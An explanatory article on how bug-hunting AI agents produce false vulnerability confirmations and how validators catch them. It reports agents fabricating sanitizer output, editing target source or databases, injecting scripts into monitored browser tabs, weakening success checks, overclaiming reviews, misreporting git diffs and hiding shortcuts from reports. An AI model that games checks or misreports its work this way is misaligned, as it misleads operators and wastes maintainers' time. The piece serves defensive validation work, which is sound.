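# False Confirmations by Bug-Hunting AI Agents and Independent Re-Execution of Their Proofs

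## What a confirmed bug is and how a confirmation can be false

A bug-hunting agent is a language model with tools (usually a shell and a compiler, sometimes a browser) that searches for and reports vulnerabilities in software. Its target is one program at a fixed revision, in one build and one configuration. Language models can write a convincing bug report about code that has no bug, so the people who run these agents generally also ask for a proof of concept (PoC), which is an input, a script or a sequence of requests that triggers the failure. A bug counts as confirmed once a run of its PoC produces the failure the agent claimed.

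A confirmation is false when the target does not have the bug. The agent may have reported a failure it never observed (a fabricated confirmation). It may have observed a real failure that occurred only because the agent had changed the target, the target's state or the program that feeds in the PoC (a tampered confirmation). Or it may have altered the test for success, or written one so loose that it passes without showing the bug (a weakened check).

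### A safe function and an unsafe one

Twelve lines of C are enough to show all of this.

```c
#include <string.h>
int read_record(const unsigned char *data, size_t len) {
    unsigned char buf[64] = {0};
    if (len > 64) return -1;      /* too long: reject */
    memcpy(buf, data, len);
    return buf[0];
}
int read_footer(const unsigned char *data, size_t len) {
    unsigned char buf[64] = {0};
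    memcpy(buf, data, len);       /* no length check */
    return buf[0];
}
```

Both functions copy `len` bytes into a 64-byte buffer. `read_record` first rejects anything longer than 64 bytes, so it is safe. `read_footer` doesn't check the length, so a 100-byte file makes it write 36 bytes past the end of the buffer.

Neither function runs by itself, so each needs a harness, a small program or script that feeds a PoC to the target. The compiler project LLVM describes the usual form in its documentation for libFuzzer, a library for testing code with many generated inputs. The harness is a function that takes an array of bytes and passes them to the interface under test. Suppose the harness here reads a file, passes its bytes to one of the two functions, and exits with code 0 if the function returns normally and code 1 if it returns -1.

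An overflow does not always crash a program, which may carry on as if nothing had happened. Testers therefore compile the target with a sanitizer, compiler instrumentation that stops the program and prints a report when it misuses memory. With AddressSanitizer switched on, the 100-byte file and `read_footer` produce something like this (shortened):

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: stack-buffer-overflow
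WRITE of size 100
    #0 in __asan_memcpy
    #1 in read_footer parser.c:10
    #2 in main harness.c:21
```

*ASan*, a teaching page from the University of New South Wales, explains how to read a full AddressSanitizer report, which gives the kind of error, the size of the bad access and whether it was a read or a write, the chain of function calls that led to it, and a map of the surrounding memory.

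The last element is the oracle, the rule for judging whether a run succeeded or failed. A sensible oracle here would be "a sanitizer report whose stack trace names `read_footer`". LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* manual describes the tool as free of false alarms, though the sample output on the UNSW page includes a hint that programs that handle their stack in unusual ways can trigger one. The report is therefore strong evidence about the program that ran, but it gives no evidence of which program that was.

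### From hypothesis to accepted report

*The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation's security team runs many agents against one codebase. Before a candidate counts as a finding, the agent has to write down the component and entry point, the property that should hold, how that property might fail, and what observable event would prove the failure. It also has to provide a self-contained artifact that reproduces the failure. The `read_footer` bug would go through roughly these steps, and at nearly every step the agent can write to something that later counts as evidence.

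1. *Hypothesis.* The agent reads the source and notes that `read_footer` trusts the length of its input. The same note names the observable proof, so the agent has just drafted the **oracle**.
2. *Build.* It compiles the target with AddressSanitizer in its own working copy. It can write to the **source code, the compiler flags and the configuration**.
3. *PoC and harness.* It creates the 100-byte file and often the **harness** too. In the workflow of APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), from the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, the two are one object: the PoC is itself an executable harness.
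4. *Run.* The program may read files, database rows or session data, all of them **state** that the agent can change beforehand. Its output goes to a terminal or a **log**, which the agent can usually edit.
5. *Judgement.* A script, or the agent, applies the oracle. If the **script** sits in the working copy, it is as editable as the rest.
6. *Write-up.* The agent composes the **report**, including whatever sanitizer output it pastes in.
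7. *Acceptance.* A validator, the component that accepts or rejects a submitted finding, gives the verdict.

The agent has to write the PoC and the write-up, and often the harness. Most of its other write access comes with the environment it works in, and in some tasks the agent builds that environment too. In *ReproBench* (2026), agents must reproduce known vulnerabilities in device firmware given only a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. The benchmark deliberately provides no prepared environment, so the agent must first recreate one in which the firmware runs. *BenchShield* (2026) points out that, in scoring agents generally, state under the agent's control builds up over many actions and can affect how the result is computed.

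Step 7 is the first step that can be kept out of the agent's control. Besides reading the write-up, a validator can rerun the submitted PoC in a fresh, unmodified environment that the agent cannot write to. This is called independent re-execution. The validator can also add control runs, in which the failure should not appear. A patched control runs the PoC on patched code, and a benign control runs harmless input on the original code. For `read_footer`, the patched control would run the 100-byte file once the code has the missing length check, and the benign control would run a ten-byte file on the code without the check. The validator can still make a false acceptance, by passing a finding that is not real, or a false rejection, by refusing one that is.

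### Three false confirmations and a true one

Now suppose that the agent claims an overflow in `read_record`, the safe function. The PoC is the same 100-byte file. On the untouched code the function returns -1, the harness exits with code 1, and AddressSanitizer prints nothing. The agent can nevertheless arrive at "confirmed":

| Claim | Code that ran | What the run produced | Rule behind the "success" |
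|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow in `read_record` (fabricated) | None | Nothing; the agent composed the crash text | Sanitizer report naming `read_record` |
| Overflow in `read_record` (tampered) | `read_record` without its length check | A genuine sanitizer report naming `read_record` | Sanitizer report naming `read_record` |
| Overflow in `read_record` (weakened check) | The original | Exit code 1, no sanitizer report | Non-zero exit code |
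| Overflow in `read_footer` (true) | The original | A genuine sanitizer report naming `read_footer` | Sanitizer report naming `read_footer` |

The write-ups for the first, second and fourth rows look much the same to a reviewer who sees nothing else. The tampered one is probably the hardest to doubt by reading, because its sanitizer output is real, although it describes a program that nobody ships. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean the company's whole pipeline of agents, reports from experience that an agent will edit the source so that its exploit works and then report the bug it has just created.

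The weakened rule in the third row would accept every real sanitizer crash, because LLVM documents that a program stopped by AddressSanitizer exits with a non-zero code. But it would also accept every input that the harness reports as rejected, and `read_record` is supposed to reject bad input. Cloudflare has encountered a cruder false confirmation, in which a test shows that a function for executing commands executes commands and presents this as a critical vulnerability. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), a study of published vulnerability-validation artifacts, likewise holds that running and printing a marker is not enough to show that an artifact has reproduced the CVE.

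Some false confirmations involve no alteration. Baxevanis lists a panic (a deliberate abort on an internal error) that occurs only in a debug build. In the build that users receive, the number wraps around and nothing crashes, so the definition of the target should include the build. He also lists reproducers with a hand-built internal value that no attacker's input could produce. The `read_footer` row has a minor version of this problem. The overflow is real, but the harness calls the function directly, so it doesn't show whether an outsider can get a 100-byte footer to that function.

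### Gaming, mistakes and hallucinations

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many papers call this reward hacking. In the lead example, a simulated robot was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the robot flipped the red block over, which raised that face without putting the block on the blue one.

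Deleting the length check from `read_record` has the same structure. The rule required a sanitizer report naming that function, and the agent obtained one, but the report didn't show whether the target is vulnerable, which was the rule's purpose. Rewriting the rule goes further because it changes the specification itself. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly assume the agent's actions cannot do this. That is true in a sealed simulator, but not when the agent can access the file that holds the specification. They call the resulting problem reward tampering. A fabricated crash also fits the definition when nobody re-runs anything, because the working criterion is then only that the write-up contains a sanitizer report.

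An agent can also make an honest mistake, where it runs something, sees a real result and draws the wrong conclusion from it. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search 50 web applications for cross-site scripting (XSS) flaws, which let an attacker's script run in another user's browser. The agent checked its own findings and reported 27 vulnerabilities, of which 10 were real. For most of the false ones, it had fetched a page with a command-line tool, seen the attack text in the returned HTML and declared success, although no browser had executed anything.

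A result is hallucinated when the model writes text that looks like tool output without having run anything. Cloudflare links hallucination to overfull context windows (the text a model can work with at once) and keeps each agent's window less than a quarter full.

In practice, specification gaming can be hard to distinguish from poor work. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna's 2018 list, reserves the term for solutions that are clearly hacks and excludes merely poor ones, but deciding what is clearly a hack takes judgment. An agent might use "non-zero exit code" as its check because that is the shortest line of script, or remove a length check to see what happens and lose track of the change fifty commands later. A transcript may or may not show whether such a step was a hack or just poor work.

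The validator can reject a false confirmation without determining its cause. It runs the submitted PoC against the unmodified target and checks whether the target fails under the original rule. In the `read_record` case the target does not fail, so the evidence is void whether the agent misread a log, invented one or edited the code. The cause does matter for making such submissions rarer, because a clearer instruction may correct a misunderstanding but do little about gaming.

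### Why more access made the problem worse

A fuzzer, which runs a program on many generated inputs, returns a crash and a stack trace. An agent, as Baxevanis notes, adds a call chain, an impact claim, a suggested severity and a PoC that runs. These make the result easy to trust, especially the running PoC. But an agent writes a worthless report as quickly and confidently as a real one. The number of candidates makes the problem worse. Cloudflare's discovery pipeline had produced 20,799 raw candidates by June 2026.

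An agent's persuasive prose would be manageable if the run behind it were sound, but the agent now produces the run as well. The Decoder's *Cloudflare says Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds exploit chains* reports that earlier models often found the same individual bugs but left open whether anyone could exploit them, whereas Mythos Preview, a security-focused model, writes, compiles and runs its own proof. This kind of control over the run also causes trouble outside security. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) mentions agents that earn full marks by deleting failing tests or patching the program that grades them.

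Lyu and colleagues found that an ordinary runtime check, which looked stricter than the agent's own judgement, let through far more false claims when the agent could interfere with it. The check was to watch a browser for script execution, which was a good test for older XSS scanners because they probe an application from outside. But this agent had the source code, a shell and control of the browser, so it could make a script run without a real vulnerability. It could write the attack text straight into the database, change the application's code, inject script into the browser tab under observation, or use administrator rights that no real attacker would have. On 27 applications, the agent judging itself made 11 claims, of which 5 were real and 6 false. When success depended on script execution in the browser, it made 111 claims, of which 10 were real and 101 false. These results cover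 one model (Claude Opus 4.6) and one class of bug, so the ratio may not carry over to other settings.

Taking away the agent's access to source code and a shell would be the obvious remedy, but it would limit what the agent can test. On the full set of 50 applications, the outside-only scanner ZAP could not get past start-up, login or health-check pages on 19, and none of the three scanners that Lyu and colleagues tried found a real XSS bug. The agent with source code and a shell could exercise all 50. Cloudflare credits its biggest jump in quality to giving its agents a sandbox in which to crash programs. It lets the agents experiment freely there but, as a safeguard, requires every confirmed finding to come with a PoC that runs against the original, unmodified codebase.

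## Detecting crashes and successes the agent never observed

An agent can arrive at a fabricated confirmation of an overflow in `read_record`, the safe function, in three ways.

An agent may report a crash without running any code. It reads the source, decides that a `memcpy` looks dangerous, and writes the AddressSanitizer output it would expect to see into its report.

The agent may run the PoC and get a different result. `read_record` rejects the 100-byte file, and the agent mistakes the harness's non-zero exit code for a crash.

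Or the PoC may print its own success message. Suppose it is a script that runs the harness on the file and then prints `VULNERABILITY_TRIGGERED`. That line appears in the log whatever `read_record` did. The log is genuine, but no overflow happened. (If the oracle accepts the line, this is a weakened check as well, so the two categories overlap.)

### Runs that showed something else

Most of the self-judged cross-site scripting findings that Lyu and colleagues collected are of the second kind. Claude Code had $20 and five hours for each of 50 web applications. Its prompt required it to produce a PoC for every candidate and verify it against the running application before reporting it. The researchers then replayed each reported attack in a real browser, rebuilding it first where necessary. They counted an attack as real only if the attacker's script ran in the victim's browser while the attacker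 and victim each had only the access they would have in a real attack.

Ten of the agent's 27 reports described real findings. The proofs for four of these worked as submitted, and the researchers had to repair the other six by hand. So only about 15% of the reports came with a proof that a reviewer could run without fixing it first.

In most of the false reports, the agent's evidence was attack text in HTML it had fetched with curl, a command-line tool that downloads pages but cannot run JavaScript. The text in the response shows that the server sent it back, but a browser may still treat it as plain text (inside a text box, for instance) or refuse to run it under the site's security policy. The agent had followed the instruction to verify, but it had not checked whether the attack text ran in a browser.

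When the same agent had to submit its PoCs to the researchers' validator, which replays them in a browser, it produced 30 accepted findings, all real. The researchers built the validator and decided which findings were real, though maintainers have since acknowledged 12 of the 24 that were previously unknown. Some of the increase from 10 to 30 probably comes from feedback, because the agent received a reason when the validator rejected a candidate. But Lyu and colleagues also noticed, in their smaller experiment on 27 applications, that the self-judging agent often convinced itself it had succeeded and stopped before it reached a real bug, so a false confirmation can make the agent miss a real bug as well as waste a reviewer's time.

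An agent can also run the right program and still report a vulnerability that isn't there. In *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?*, a computer scientist describes telling Claude to test its results and report only confirmed cases of remote code execution. Claude attacked `htmltree`, a small Perl script, and reported a working exploit. The exploit set an environment variable that controls where Perl looks for modules, and Perl loaded a malicious module from that location, as it is designed to do.

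When told to try harder, Claude replaced a file with a symbolic link between a script's check of the file and its read, then reported that it had bypassed a security control. The script did follow the link, but the manual describes the check only as a test for whether something is a plain file. Claude had assumed it was a security control. Claude had run both tests, and neither showed a vulnerability.

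### Oracles that search for a success message

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, present Cve2PoC, a pipeline that turns public descriptions of known vulnerabilities into PoCs for JavaScript, Python and Go. One loop repairs faulty code and the other replaces a faulty plan of attack. The component that writes the PoC also puts a success marker into it, such as the `VULNERABILITY_TRIGGERED` line above. The pipeline then judges the run in up to three layers:

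1. *Exit status.* A rule rejects scripts that time out, exit with an error or print a fatal one such as a missing module. Scripts that exit with code 0 go on to the next layer.
2. *Patterns.* A search of the output looks for success markers and for evidence specific to the vulnerability, such as confirmation that a file now exists. A match counts as a high-confidence success.
3. *Model as judge.* If the patterns are inconclusive, a language model reads the output together with the vulnerability's description and decides.

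This order saves money, because most runs never reach the model. But the second layer looks for a string that comes from the PoC, which the same pipeline wrote. A match shows only that execution reached a print statement. The `read_record` script from the start of this section would exit with code 0 and match the pattern, so its output would never reach the model, which might have flagged the missing sanitizer report.

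If someone applied the same layers to C, the first layer would probably also reject a genuine PoC for `read_footer` when the sanitizer ended the process with a non-zero exit code. This would matter to anyone who copied the design, though it isn't a fault in Cve2PoC, which was not tested on C.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Cve2PoC gives a run its top score when it detects the marker and counts the vulnerability as confirmed, and it revises failed attempts up to a fixed limit. A loop that rewrites a program until a certain string appears tends to end with a program that prints that string, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

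A marker can still be good evidence if the script prints it only after testing for the effect. Liu and colleagues describe one such case involving prototype pollution, a bug that lets an attacker add properties to JavaScript objects across a program. The first attempt printed "pollution not achieved", while the successful one printed the planted property and its value. A reviewer should therefore read the PoC and check whether it can reach the print statement without the bug.

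Liu and colleagues report that Cve2PoC reproduced 82.9% of 387 vulnerabilities in npm packages, and 75.2% when keyword matching replaced the model judge. They attribute the drop to keyword matching mistaking successes for failures and failures for successes. Both figures rely on the pipeline's own oracle, so neither shows how many reported successes were false. Three security professionals read 100 of the successful PoCs, but they scored readability, reusability and professionalism. The paper's definition of a valid PoC requires it to fail on patched code, yet none of the three layers tests this.

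### Agents that report work they did not do

The agents discussed so far had all run something. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents claim to have done work they skipped. It gave twelve models file-review tasks, one of them a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the record of the agent's tool calls. The test was lenient, since a file counted as touched if a single line unique to it had appeared in any tool's output.

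In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that had touched every file. The coverage figures come from the tool records, but another language model labeled what each agent claimed, so those labels are somewhat less reliable.

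This study counted agents' claims to have read files, and the rate for claims to have run a PoC could be quite different. Agents may invent runs less often, because running a PoC is a single conspicuous step while a skipped file is one of many, but the figures here don't show whether they do.

Agents have misreported a command's output. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures by hand among 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools. In one issue from September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed a configuration file after a user had told it not to modify existing code. It then claimed to have reverted the file and stated that `git diff` showed no changes when changes were still there. In another issue, an agent fabricated a git history to hide its errors. Coding agents can run commands, so a lack of tools is a poor explanation for either case.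 Because people file issues when something has gone wrong, the collection can't show how often agents do this.

Smyth and colleagues cite one study of ordinary use, by Tang and colleagues (2026), which examined 20,574 coding-agent sessions and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes. They also note that Anthropic acknowledges its model Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In a bug-hunting pipeline where one agent searches and another writes up the findings, the second could report a crash that the first invented.

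### Invented traces sent to maintainers

The best-known examples of reports not based on an actual run come from the curl project, which maintains the download tool mentioned above. In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, submitted in May 2025 through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, evilginx (2025) claimed memory corruption in curl 8.13.0. The report included server code, a launch script, a session in the debugger GDB and the contents of a processor register filled with attacker-supplied bytes.

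In the slides for his February 2026 talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026) notes that in his example of such a report, the function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the debugger session and register contents are made up. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of the talk for the news site LWN, identifies the example as the HTTP/3 report. Stenberg told the audience he had wasted far too much time on it. A summary of an interview with him by Open Source Security (2025) also mentions invented memory addresses and non-existent functions, but it probably concerns the same report and shouldn't count as a second case.

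In hindsight, the text itself contains warning signs. It presents the crash trace as a prediction, under the heading "Expected Output". The accompanying patch identifies file versions by the hashes `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`, which look like placeholders. The debugger commands set a breakpoint on the supposedly faulty function, but the output shows the crash without a stop at the breakpoint.

This report looks like model output pasted by a person, whom Stenberg would call a "copy-and-paste proxy". Nothing in it suggests that an agent built and ran curl, though an outsider can't rule that out. The difference matters because an agent's operator can check its tool-call record, while a maintainer who receives a pasted report has only the text.

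Such reports are no longer typical at curl. Brockmeier reports that by early 2026 Stenberg estimated that one in 20 or 30 security reports was real, down from about one in six, and that the project had ended its bug bounty. In April, Stenberg declared the problem of junk reports over in his blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). He wrote that almost every report now involved AI, most were of very high quality, and 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities. In May, he said the project was receiving more than one report a day, typically long and detailed (Willison 2026). Better tools or the end of bounty payments may explain the improvement. A maintainer now has less reason to suspect that a crash is invented because the report seems to be written by AI.

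### Inspecting a claimed run

Suppose an agent submits this as proof of an overflow in `read_record`:

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: stack-buffer-overflow
WRITE of size 100
    #1 in read_record parser.c:5
    #2 in main harness.c:21
```

The operator's recording of the same session shows this:

```
$ ./harness poc.bin
$ echo $?
1
```

The operator needs a log that the surrounding system captured and the agent could not edit, because a log that the agent saved in its own working copy is no more reliable than the rest of its report.

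1. **Compare the raw log with the report.** Search the log for the exact error, then check the exit code, the size of the access and the memory addresses. AddressSanitizer's addresses and process number usually change between runs, so pasted output should match one particular run. Here the log contains no sanitizer report at all, and the claim fails. This step misses output that the PoC printed itself, which may even look like a sanitizer report. It would also have passed most of the false cross-site scripting findings, because the attack text really was in the HTML.

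2. **Compare the tool-call record with the claimed runs.** For each claimed run, find the call, its arguments and the output it returned. Smyth and colleagues did not accept a filename or a command as evidence that an agent had read a file, and required some of the file's content in the output. The same standard suits PoCs, where a command that mentions `poc.bin` doesn't show what happened to it. Include the records of subagents, which some tools store separately. This step catches a run that never took place, but it misses a run that the agent misinterpreted. Both `htmltree` attacks would pass.

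3. **Look up every file, function and line the report cites.** Do this at the exact revision under test. For a pasted report, which has no tool record, the inspection starts here, and curl's HTTP/3 report would have failed within minutes. The lookup can raise a false alarm if a name belongs to a dependency or if a macro generates it. It misses any fabrication built from real names, which an agent with the source code can easily supply. `read_record` exists, and line 5 of `parser.c` does contain its `memcpy`.

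4. **Check the stack trace against the actual build.** Use the build's debugging symbols to see whether its addresses correspond to the functions and lines in the trace, and whether each function can call the next. An optimising compiler may merge functions, so a missing entry can be innocent. Then read the code along that path. In `read_record`, line 4 returns whenever the input is longer than 64 bytes, so line 5 can never write 100 bytes, and the trace is impossible in the original source. In a large program the same reasoning may be as hard as finding the bug in the first place. This step also misses a plausible trace that nobody ever observed, and a genuine one from an altered copy of the target whose line numbers still agree with the original.

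## Detecting failures made by altering the target or its surroundings

Suppose the agent comments out line 4 of `parser.c`, which holds the length check in `read_record`, and runs the 100-byte file again. AddressSanitizer now reports a 100-byte write at line 5. The log contains the report, the tool-call record contains the run, and every line number matches the original source because commenting out a line doesn't change the numbering. A reviewer could discover that the claim is false only by reading the original function along the reported path.

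In a tampered confirmation like this one, the log is genuine, and the reviewer has to find out what ran. The table groups these confirmations by what the agent changed.

| What the agent changed | Example | What the report contains | Trace left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | `read_record` without its length check | A genuine sanitizer report naming `read_record` | `parser.c` differs from the fixed revision |
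| Stored state | A comment containing a script, written straight into the database | A page on which the script runs | A database row that no logged request accounts for |
| Configuration | A setting that lets users post raw HTML, switched on for the test | A request, and a page on which the script runs | A different settings file, environment variable or start-up command |
| Build options | A debug build in place of the release build | A genuine panic message with a file and line | Compiler flags that differ from those of the shipped build |
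| Harness | A private copy of `read_record` inside `harness.c`, without the check | A genuine sanitizer report naming `read_record` | A stack trace that points to `harness.c` instead of `parser.c` |
| Observed browser or process | A script that the agent's own automation put into the open tab | A signal from the browser that the script ran | An injection command in the automation log |

### Source code and dependencies

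Cloudflare reported in June 2026 that its agents edit source code to make their exploits work. By then it had run its pipeline on 128 repositories in languages from C to TypeScript, so the behaviour is probably not specific to one codebase. But this is an engineering team's observation, not a measurement, so an operator can't use it to predict what share of findings will depend on an edit.

Some of these edits may start as ordinary attempts to get code to compile. Cloudflare's agents compile fragments of a program and build small versions of it to attack, and getting a fragment to compile often requires removing code. If the removed code includes the caller that checks the length, the fragment will have an overflow that the full program doesn't have.

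Comparing the source tree with the fixed revision exposes an edit only if the edit is still there. If an agent restores line 4 after its successful run, the source tree will be clean, but the executable will still be the one built from the altered source, so the reviewer needs to compare the executable as well. The reference copy should also come from outside the agent's working copy, because an agent may fabricate the version history, as one did in the GitHub issues that Al Hasan and Biswas studied.

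An agent may alter a target by changing the version of a third-party library it uses. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, includes changed dependency pins, which fix the library versions a project uses, among the signs that an agent has tampered with a test's environment. A bug-hunting agent could similarly build the target against an old library version with a known flaw. The project's own code would be unchanged apart from a line or two in a version file, and the crash would be real, but in a library version that the target doesn't ship with.

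### Settings and builds that users do not have

The PentesterLab newsletter *Reward hacking, shrinking harnesses, LLM-first SAST and agents that cheat* (2026) discusses the security company Securifera's account of using AI for offensive work. According to the newsletter, an agent asked to prove that a flaw is exploitable may quietly change the target's configuration, use information an attacker should not have, or alter the original assumptions. The newsletter's author has also often seen agents cheat. This evidence is second-hand and includes no worked case, so it supports the claim that agents do this but doesn't show how often they do it or which settings they change.

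A changed setting may be harder to spot in a write-up than changed code. Most PoCs for a server first start it with some options, so one extra option looks like ordinary set-up.

Build options can cause a failure even if the agent edits nothing. According to Baxevanis, the debug-only panic is one of three false positives that the Ethereum Foundation's team sees repeatedly. In the programming language Rust, for example, a debug build checks each addition by default, so adding one to an 8-bit counter at its maximum of 255 stops the program with a panic. A release build omits the check by default, and the counter wraps around to 0. An agent that compiles the target in debug mode gets a genuine panic message with a file and line number, and may report that any remote peer can crash the program, even though the release build that users run would continue running.

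The wrapped number could still cause trouble, for instance if the program later uses it as a length, but that would be a different claim and would need its own PoC. A panic is not suspicious in itself. CVE-2026-34219, the one finding that Baxevanis names as public, is a panic that an attacker can trigger remotely in gossipsub, part of the networking layer of the software that Ethereum's consensus depends on.

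### Harnesses and observed processes

A test harness can contain a bug that the target lacks. SecHub's *Hacking using AI-written exploits*, a short summary of two papers, describes PoCs that include a simplified copy of the vulnerable logic and report success against that copy. It also describes PoCs that were supposed to make the target create a file but created the file themselves. The summary offers little evidence of how common either failure is, but both are easy to detect because such a PoC would still succeed with the target switched off.

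*The Verification Horizon* also lists changes to the settings around a harness (timeouts, retries and test selection) as evidence of tampering. For example, if an agent claims that a request hangs a server but has cut the harness's timeout from thirty seconds to one, the harness will count a slow but correct reply as a hang.

An agent can also bring down the observed process without triggering the claimed bug. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) cites cases from its evaluation logs in which models crashed servers with generic denial-of-service attacks instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. Overloading a server doesn't show that it has a memory error, and the same attack would probably take down a patched version. The operating system's records usually help identify the cause, since a memory fault, a kill signal from another process and a shortage of memory leave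 different entries.

If a harness passes the target a value that no real input could produce, the proof is false, but this classification misses it because nothing was altered.

### Contamination, self-injection and the wrong user

Most measurements of tampering concern web applications. Lyu and colleagues sort the ways their agent fooled the browser check into three classes.

*State or source contamination* covers direct writes to the database, changes to the application's code, altered session data or uploads, and attack text planted through an internal administrative interface that a realistic attacker could not reach.

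In *self-injection*, the agent puts its script into the browser tab that the validator monitors. The validator correctly detects that a script ran, but the application played no part.

*Threat-model mismatch* requires no alteration, so it has no row in the table above. The attack text reaches the browser through the application, but the person who put it there or the person it harms doesn't fit the threat model. For example, agents often receive administrator credentials so that they can explore the whole application. If the application lets administrators add their own HTML, an agent can use that feature to run a script and report a vulnerability. An agent may also report a script that runs only in the attacker's own browser.

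Of the 111 claims that passed the bare browser check on 27 applications, 101 were false, but Lyu and colleagues do not break these down by class. The closest substitute for a breakdown is a series of further runs, each adding one safeguard. False claims fell to 54 when they reset the application before every check, to 18 when they also restricted what a PoC could do, and to none when they also enforced the two roles.

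The differences between the totals, 47 claims for contamination, 36 for self-injection and 18 for the wrong role, are not reliable counts of each cause, because each total comes from a separate configuration in which the agent searched again. The number of real bugs also changed, from 10 to 13 and then 14. An agent that loses one shortcut can also take another, so some of the 54 may be claims it would have made through the database if that had still worked. Contamination was certainly common, though, since Lyu and colleagues observe that, under the bare browser check, the agent often ran commands on the server to change the database or the file system.

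After the reset, 54 of 67 claims were still false, so a reviewer who looks only for altered files and planted database rows would probably miss a large share of the false claims on targets like these.

### What the agent leaves out of its report

Asking an agent what it changed is not a dependable check. CyberScoop reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a system to obtain a secret string (the flag). All five models tried to cheat. They did not reliably admit it when asked, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

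Koyalwar, in *Watching Agents Work*, followed one such omission turn by turn. The study ran open and closed models against 54 usable web targets without giving them source code or hints. On one target, the model had a working SQL injection (a way to slip commands into a database query) by turn six. At turn eleven it found an exposed credential and used it to take the flag. Its final report described a clean solve and did not mention the credential. Koyalwar audited a subset of the runs for this, and in roughly a quarter of them the model obtained the flag by some side route.

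The quarter shouldn't be read as a rate of tampering, because taking a shortcut to a flag differs from editing a target. The omission still matters because a reader of that report would have had no reason to look for the credential. Koyalwar also found that models interfered with the test equipment most often when a task had no solution. An agent told to prove an overflow in `read_record` also has a task with no solution.

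In the same study, the record of the run contained warning signs before the side routes, such as a model deciding that a control service on another port was part of the challenge. Koyalwar could follow these signs best in open models, which expose their reasoning. The closed models provided only a summary, so the operator of a closed model has to rely mainly on the commands.

### Comparing the run with the fixed revision

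The reviewer needs a reference that the agent never had write access to: the source at the fixed revision, its dependencies, the release build's settings and a clean copy of the initial database. Baxevanis recommends recording what produced each artifact and against which revision, and using one environment and one way to build and run. Without these, a difference between two runs could come from either the machine or the agent.

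Start with the files. Compute a hash of each one in the agent's copy and in the reference, and examine every file whose hash differs. For the edited `read_record`, a line-by-line comparison gives this:

```
--- reference/parser.c
+++ submitted/parser.c
@@ -4 +4 @@
-    if (len > 64) return -1;      /* too long: reject */
+    /* if (len > 64) return -1; */
```

The comparison should include files that version control ignores, since the target may load a new module that an ordinary diff wouldn't list. A reviewer can then rebuild the executable from the reference and compare it with the target's. Timestamps and folder names can make two untampered builds differ, so a mismatch calls for a closer look but doesn't prove tampering.

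Comparing the database and upload folders after the successful run with the clean copy shows which stored data is new or changed. Each change should match a request in the server's log, sent from the account that the claimed attacker would have. Scheduled jobs also write to databases, so they will cause some false alarms. Requests from an administrator's account need particular attention because their log entries look normal.

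The target's final state may not show whether an agent exploited a flaw or altered the target directly. Lyu and colleagues describe a real flaw in the wiki software Docmost that let an attacker upload an SVG image containing a script as an ordinary attachment, then make the application serve it from an address meant for avatars and logos. An agent with a shell could have made a script run by writing the file directly to storage. A reviewer who finds such a file in the storage folder has to trace how it got there, since only an upload through the application supports the claim.

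The next step is to compare the compiler flags, enabled features, environment variables and start-up command with those of the shipped build. This comparison catches the debug-only panic, which the file comparison would miss. This step also includes checking the stack trace, because a failing function defined in a harness file is not part of the target.

The last step is to search the tool-call record for anything that wrote to the target or the browser before the successful run, including changes the agent later undid. A long session will contain many such writes, most of them harmless.

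### When a change is legitimate

Testers often change targets for good reasons, so rejecting every finding that involved a change would discard most real ones. It is better to check whether the change would be present where the claimed attacker operates, which requires knowing who the attacker is. Before Cloudflare's agents can file a finding, they must state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses or which assumption it breaks. This requirement also removes empty findings, such as that a user with write access to a database can write to it.

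Adding a sanitizer can pass the test, even though hardly anyone ships a program with AddressSanitizer switched on. `read_footer` writes past its buffer in the shipped build too, and the sanitizer only makes the error visible. The debug build in Baxevanis's example also shows a real error, a number that became too large, but the claim that the input crashes the program is false for the build users run. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the claimed failure would occur in the program an attacker would target, even without the tool that detected it.

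An isolated harness is harder to judge. Cloudflare's example of good evidence is an agent that compiles a thirty-line parsing loop with memory protection and shows that the program reads from the wrong place. Such a harness can be the clearest way to demonstrate a faulty function, but, as with `read_footer`, the agent must still argue that attacker-controlled data reaches the function. Baxevanis's team asks whether a real attacker can reach each surviving candidate in a normal configuration.

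If the documentation offers an optional feature for ordinary use, a bug that appears only when the feature is on is still a bug for the people who use it, and the report should name the setting. A bug that requires a switch documented as unsafe and for development only is different, because no attacker should find that switch on in a live installation. Many settings fall between these two cases, and a reviewer may have to ask the maintainers about them.

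A finding can still be valid when the attacker needs administrator rights. The accepted findings of Lyu and colleagues include one in the web application Wallos that let one administrator attack another, and the maintainers patched it. The researchers set each application's attacker and victim roles before the run, using its security documentation where it had any. They acknowledge that a wrong role would let false claims through, most seriously if the supposed attacker is someone the application trusts to write HTML.

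## Detecting checks weakened until a proof passes

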